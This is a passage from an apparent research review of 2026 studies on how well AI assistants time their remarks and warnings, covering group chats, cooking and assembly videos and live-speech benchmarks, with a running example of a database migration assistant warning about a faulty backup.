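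The main measures are how often the chosen turn was at least one person's ideal turn, how often it fell inside at least one person's acceptable window, and how often it fell inside everyone's. The last measure covers only the 296 messages for which the group's windows overlapped.

| Who chose, and how | Somebody's ideal turn | Somebody's window | Everybody's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
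| Models, delayed | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The models could usually tell where a message belonged once they had read everything, but in the live set-up they often couldn't tell whether a better place was still to come. Seeing five more turns hardly helped, because the better place was often much later.

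The outside people were paid volunteers who did the live task on conversations they hadn't taken part in. They beat the models' average by 4.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give two different counts of their placements, 192 and 331, and with either count the lead could be due to chance. The models also varied widely. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, picked somebody's ideal turn 32.8% of the time, and the worst did so 6.2% of the time. The top score among 28 configurations will be partly luck, but a good model may already time a message better than a stranger would.

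Nobody tested how well the participants would have done live. They would have known their colleagues and the topic better than the volunteers did, but would have had to choose while taking part in the conversation.

### Why the models spoke too early

In the live set-up, 46.4% of the models' placements came before anybody's acceptable window opened, and only 1.0% came after every window closed. On average, participants placed messages halfway through the conversation, and the models just over a quarter of the way through. The outside people also tended to be early, with 39.7% of their placements coming before any window opened.

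Some of this follows from having to decide again at every turn. Suppose a message becomes welcome at turn 21, and at each of the 20 turns before it a model has a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to post. The chance that it gets through all 20 without posting is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%, so it will speak too early in 46% of conversations. An AI that rereads a log every few seconds has many more chances to make this mistake.

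The models' explanations suggest another cause. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort 4,349 explanations that 13 of the models gave for posting. In 92.8%, the only reason given was that the message was relevant at that point in the conversation. In 7.0%, the reason was that this was the right moment to post, and 0.14%, about six explanations, compared posting then with waiting for a later moment.

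The last figure probably understates how often the models considered waiting, because the sample contains only decisions to post and so leaves out cases where a model considered waiting and then waited. The models were also asked whether to insert the message now, without being asked to compare this turn with later ones. The explanations therefore show that models often treat relevance as a sufficient reason to speak, but not whether they would weigh waiting if told to, a question Wang and colleagues leave for later work.

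### Where the participants disagreed

It is impossible to define a perfect score on this test, because the participants often disagreed about the ideal turn. Everyone in the group chose the same turn for only 30% of messages. The choices were within two turns of each other for 54% of messages, but 19 or more turns apart for about 10%.

The participants agreed more about which turns were acceptable. Each person typically accepted a window of six or seven turns, and for 77% of messages at least one turn was acceptable to everyone. After the participants had seen each other's answers, one person's ideal turn fell inside another's window 76.1% of the time. The turn a model chose live was acceptable to 34.5% of the group on average.

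Participants mostly agreed on when the message should come if something in the conversation clearly called for it, such as a direct question about a bus fare. They disagreed when a topic came up more than once. Some wanted a suggestion about snacks when food was first mentioned, and others wanted it when the group returned to the subject much later.

A warning about a backup clearly relates to one event, the deletion of the old database. But the team needs the warning before the deletion, and probably before anyone starts talking about it. An AI that waited for someone to mention the backup would often say nothing until the 23:00 check.

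### When early is better

PITCH is weak evidence about whether an AI can time objections well. The messages offered facts, and nobody stood to lose anything if a fact arrived late. The drafting tool could write "pushback" challenging something a participant had said, so some of the 384 messages may have been objections, but Wang and colleagues don't report results by type.

The participants also judged the timing afterwards, when they knew how the conversation had gone. They may have been stricter than they would have been at the time, because they could see that a better moment was coming. The transcript was also fixed, so a message could not change what people said next. In a live conversation, a fact about hotel prices might have saved a group ten minutes of guessing, even if it came before they had raised the subject.

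The last point matters even more for warnings. If the migration assistant posts about the backup at 22:40, nobody will have mentioned backups yet. The message would probably count as premature by the standards of PITCH, but it would give the team enough time to make a new backup and reopen at midnight.

PITCH gives an early message and a late one the same score, but a team would much rather have a serious warning early, because interrupting the merge risks only a little repair work, while a late warning puts the database at risk. A model that is early 46.4% of the time and late 1.0% of the time could be tolerable if it gave only a few serious warnings, but it would be very annoying if it offered minor suggestions, such as restaurant tips.

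However, the models in PITCH already had a message worth posting and only had to choose where to put it. The migration assistant first has to notice that something is wrong. In tests where the AI must notice the problem itself, it often misses the moment altogether.

### Watching people cook and assemble things

In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings in which a human instructor watched a task through a head-mounted camera and gave advice by voice. In one collection, people mostly worked at their own pace from a recipe, and in the other they relied on the instructor for each step.

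Zhao and colleagues marked three moments for each piece of advice that the instructor gave without being prompted by the person's speech: when a sign of trouble appears, when there is enough evidence to be sure that advice is needed, and when advice stops being useful. Advice is acceptable at any time from the first moment to the third, and best at the second.

A remark at the best moment scores 1, and one outside the window scores 0. For a remark at time t, the score in between is

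before the best moment: 1 − 0.7 × ((t-best − t) / (t-best − t-first-sign))²

after the best moment: √cos(90° × (t − t-best) / (t-last − t-best))

Zhao and colleagues fitted this curve to three researchers' ratings of 79 of the instructors' remarks, each rated at six timings. Suppose the odd file name appears in the migration log at 22:40, and a line at 22:44 shows that the file wasn't compressed. The lead needs to know by 22:50 to reopen on time.

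| When the AI speaks | Score |
|---|---|
| 22:40 | 0.30 |
| 22:42 | 0.83 |
| 22:44 | 1.00 |
| 22:47 | 0.84 |
| 22:49 | 0.51 |
| 22:50 | 0 |

The curve allows for a short wait to confirm a suspicion and penalises an AI that waits until the deadline to speak, but it doesn't account for the size of the loss. A warning at 22:52 scores 0 because the service will reopen late, even though the warning could still save the database.

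When the instructor's advice was necessary but unrequested, every AI system in the study averaged below 0.07, while the human instructors scored above 0.88. The comparison favors the humans because Zhao and colleagues built the windows around advice those same instructors had given. A system also scored 0 if it said the wrong thing, so the scores don't measure timing alone.

To separate timing from the advice itself, Zhao and colleagues forced two of the systems to speak when the evidence appeared and kept them silent at other times. Gemini 3.8 Live, a Google model for live conversation, improved from 0.06 to 0.26 on unprompted advice in the recipe recordings, and to 0.35 when the researchers also told it what had just happened. Choosing the moment was therefore a large part of the problem, but the model often failed to give the right advice even when the researchers chose the moment and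 described the facts. Across the systems, results were also poor for advice prompted by an error, the closest thing in the study to an objection.

A system can catch more problems by talking all the time. Zhao and colleagues' assistant uses a structured process to decide whether the evidence justifies speaking. When they replaced that process with a language model that decided directly, the score in the recipe recordings rose from 0.05 to 0.12, but unprompted remarks rose from 1.3 to 14.8 a minute, and more than 60% of them repeated something the assistant had already said.

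The recordings also show that how often an event calls for the instructor to speak depends on the setting. When someone finished a step, the instructor needed to say something only 12.9% of the time in the recipe collection, but 65.9% of the time in the collection where people depended on the instructor. An AI that had learned when to speak with one team could therefore speak far too much or far too little with another.

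### Prompts that came at the wrong time

In *Pro²Assist*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on 20 people who wore smart glasses while making simple food and drink, such as tea and sandwiches. The assistant followed their progress and displayed instructions for the current or next step. Forty percent rated its timing excellent and 55% acceptable.

Participants complained that the assistant's messages came both too early and too late. The assistant told one participant that a step was finished while they were still scooping peanut butter. Another, who had made the dish before, got tired of waiting for instructions on a short, easy step. A delay that helps a beginner can be useless to an expert, and the assistant did not distinguish between them.

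Xu and colleagues reduced such errors by having the assistant treat a step as finished only when most of its recent readings agreed. Without this check and a rule against repeating messages, its accuracy in identifying steps fell by more than 20%, and so did its timeliness score. An AI that watches logs could also wait a few seconds for a second sign of a problem before objecting, as long as nothing irreversible is about to happen.

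The assistant stays quiet if the person's step and progress haven't changed since its last reading. This rule against repetition would be dangerous for warnings, because when a team ignores one, the unchanged situation is a reason to repeat the warning.

Pro²Assist gives step-by-step guidance and doesn't check for errors. Switching from guidance to correction seems to be hard. In *GuideMe* (2026), a benchmark for coaching from live video, models without special training spoke too often, stayed silent too often, or failed to detect when a person needed correction instead of the next instruction.

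### Training a separate model to choose the moment

If general models have poor timing, a developer can train another model to decide when they should speak. For example, Liu and colleagues' small trigger program activates a language model when help seems warranted. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for live video in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*. Their timing model monitors the video continuously and decides whether to respond, while a larger model generates the response. They trained the timing model on 224,268 sequences of decisions from about 20,000 videos, including many moments when it should stay silent.

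When Yang and colleagues told the system what kind of help to give, its F1 score was 42.4%, 6.3 points above the best competing system. Unwanted responses changed more, falling from 8.5 a minute for the general model from which they had trained the timing model to 0.04 a minute, or one every 25 minutes. GPT-6, a general model from OpenAI, scored 32.4% and made 2.5 unwanted responses a minute.

The system raised so few false alarms that its F1 score of 42% probably means it missed most of the moments when it should have spoken. That is a sensible compromise for routine help, but it would be a poor one for a warning about a backup.

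General models did better when they were told what to look for. GPT-6 scored 32.4% with a stated objective, but 25.7% when it had only a broad role and had to work out which events mattered. It also gave more false alarms with the objective. The higher score is another reason for the lead to tell the assistant on Friday what to watch for.

Developers also need to check what their timing models have learned. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, examined two benchmarks in which an AI watches someone carry out a task, confirms each finished step and raises an alarm when it sees a mistake. On one of them, a timer that did not use the video and raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step got an F1 score of 0.373 for mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. Alarms count as correct if they come within 15 seconds of the marked mistake, and many steps are similar in length, so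 a timer can score well without detecting mistakes.

The timer confirmed no steps in time, so it would be a terrible assistant. But its score shows that a system can get a respectable result on such a test without detecting anything.

To fix this, Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, both the same number of seconds into a step. In one moment, the person had finished the step or made a mistake, and in the other, neither had happened. Because the elapsed time was the same, the model had to use the picture to tell the moments apart. This cut the share of checks that produced a false alarm from 18% to 7%. At equal times, the model could tell a finished step from an unfinished one in at least 90% of pairs, and a mistake from correct work in about 76%.

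The model improved mainly by staying quiet when nothing was wrong. On the benchmark where the timer did so well, the model's score for mistakes was 0.25, still below the timer's and also below the 0.34 it got when trained without the paired moments. Teaching a model to avoid false alarms can therefore make it worse at raising true ones. A company that trains an assistant to interrupt less should separately measure how the training affects its serious warnings.

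### Tests of warnings themselves

*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test of AI warnings, a benchmark for systems that listen and speak at the same time. The benchmark includes 164 videos in which someone makes a mistake during a task, and 50 cases in which a danger gradually becomes clear from what a person is saying. The AI should speak up once there is enough evidence, while a warning is still useful.

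The 11 systems responded on time in 10.6% to 24.8% of the spoken cases. Even the best was early, late or silent in about three cases out of four. For the video mistakes, on-time rates ranged from 10.6% to 100%, which two systems reached.

The test counts a response as on time whatever it says, so the systems with perfect scores may not have given a useful warning every time. Chen and colleagues score the content separately. One small model, Aero-Realtime-4B, spoke on time in 53.7% of the video cases, but only 2.6% of its responses said what was needed.

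None of these 2026 tests gave an AI an objection to raise in a group chat, an operating room or a cockpit. DIVE's subject is the closest, but it measures warnings to one person in recorded or generated scenes, where an interruption disrupts nobody's work. PITCH involves real groups, but they face no danger.

A better test would give many teams the same hidden fault and choose at random whether the AI raises it immediately, at the next breakpoint or at a checkpoint. Researchers could then count how many teams fixed the fault in time and how many new errors the interruption caused. They would also need teams with no fault where the AI raises a false alarm, because an AI that objects to everything would do very well with the teams that have a real fault.

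### What poor timing means for each position

For ordinary remarks, the results favour a checkpoint or a queue. The models in PITCH were bad at guessing whether a better moment would come, and an AI that puts a bounced email and a few odd postcodes on a list for 23:00 doesn't have to guess. A checkpoint works for things that affect a later decision, as the postcodes do. It doesn't suit a fact about trains, which would usually be useless by the end of the chat, since most people's windows in PITCH were only six or seven turns long.

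Another advantage of a queue is that the AI only has to recognise a relevant concern, while someone on the team chooses when to hear it. PITCH doesn't show that people would choose well. Its participants picked the best turn afterwards, with the transcript in front of them, and often disagreed. If four people share a queue, a message may wait while each assumes the moment is wrong for somebody else, which is another reason to let the lead decide when to hear it.

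These results count most against the urgency threshold, because it requires comparing now with later, which the models rarely mentioned. But nobody gave those models the formula or told them when a decision was due. Ordinary software could also do much of the comparison. Once the lead has listed the irreversible steps, the software can track the deadlines, and the model only has to estimate how likely it is that something is wrong. The software would also keep the AI from missing a time by which it had planned to speak, such as 22:50.

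PITCH is somewhat reassuring for people who want immediate objections, since speaking too early is usually the less harmful mistake when the danger is real. The camera tests are more worrying, because systems missed most of the errors or raised so many alarms that a team would soon stop listening. Speaking at once helps only if the AI has noticed the problem and the team hasn't already muted it for objecting to trivial ones.

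In the suspicious backup case, an AI's poor sense of timing is a reason to post the message at 22:40 rather than wait for a better moment, which it may misjudge.
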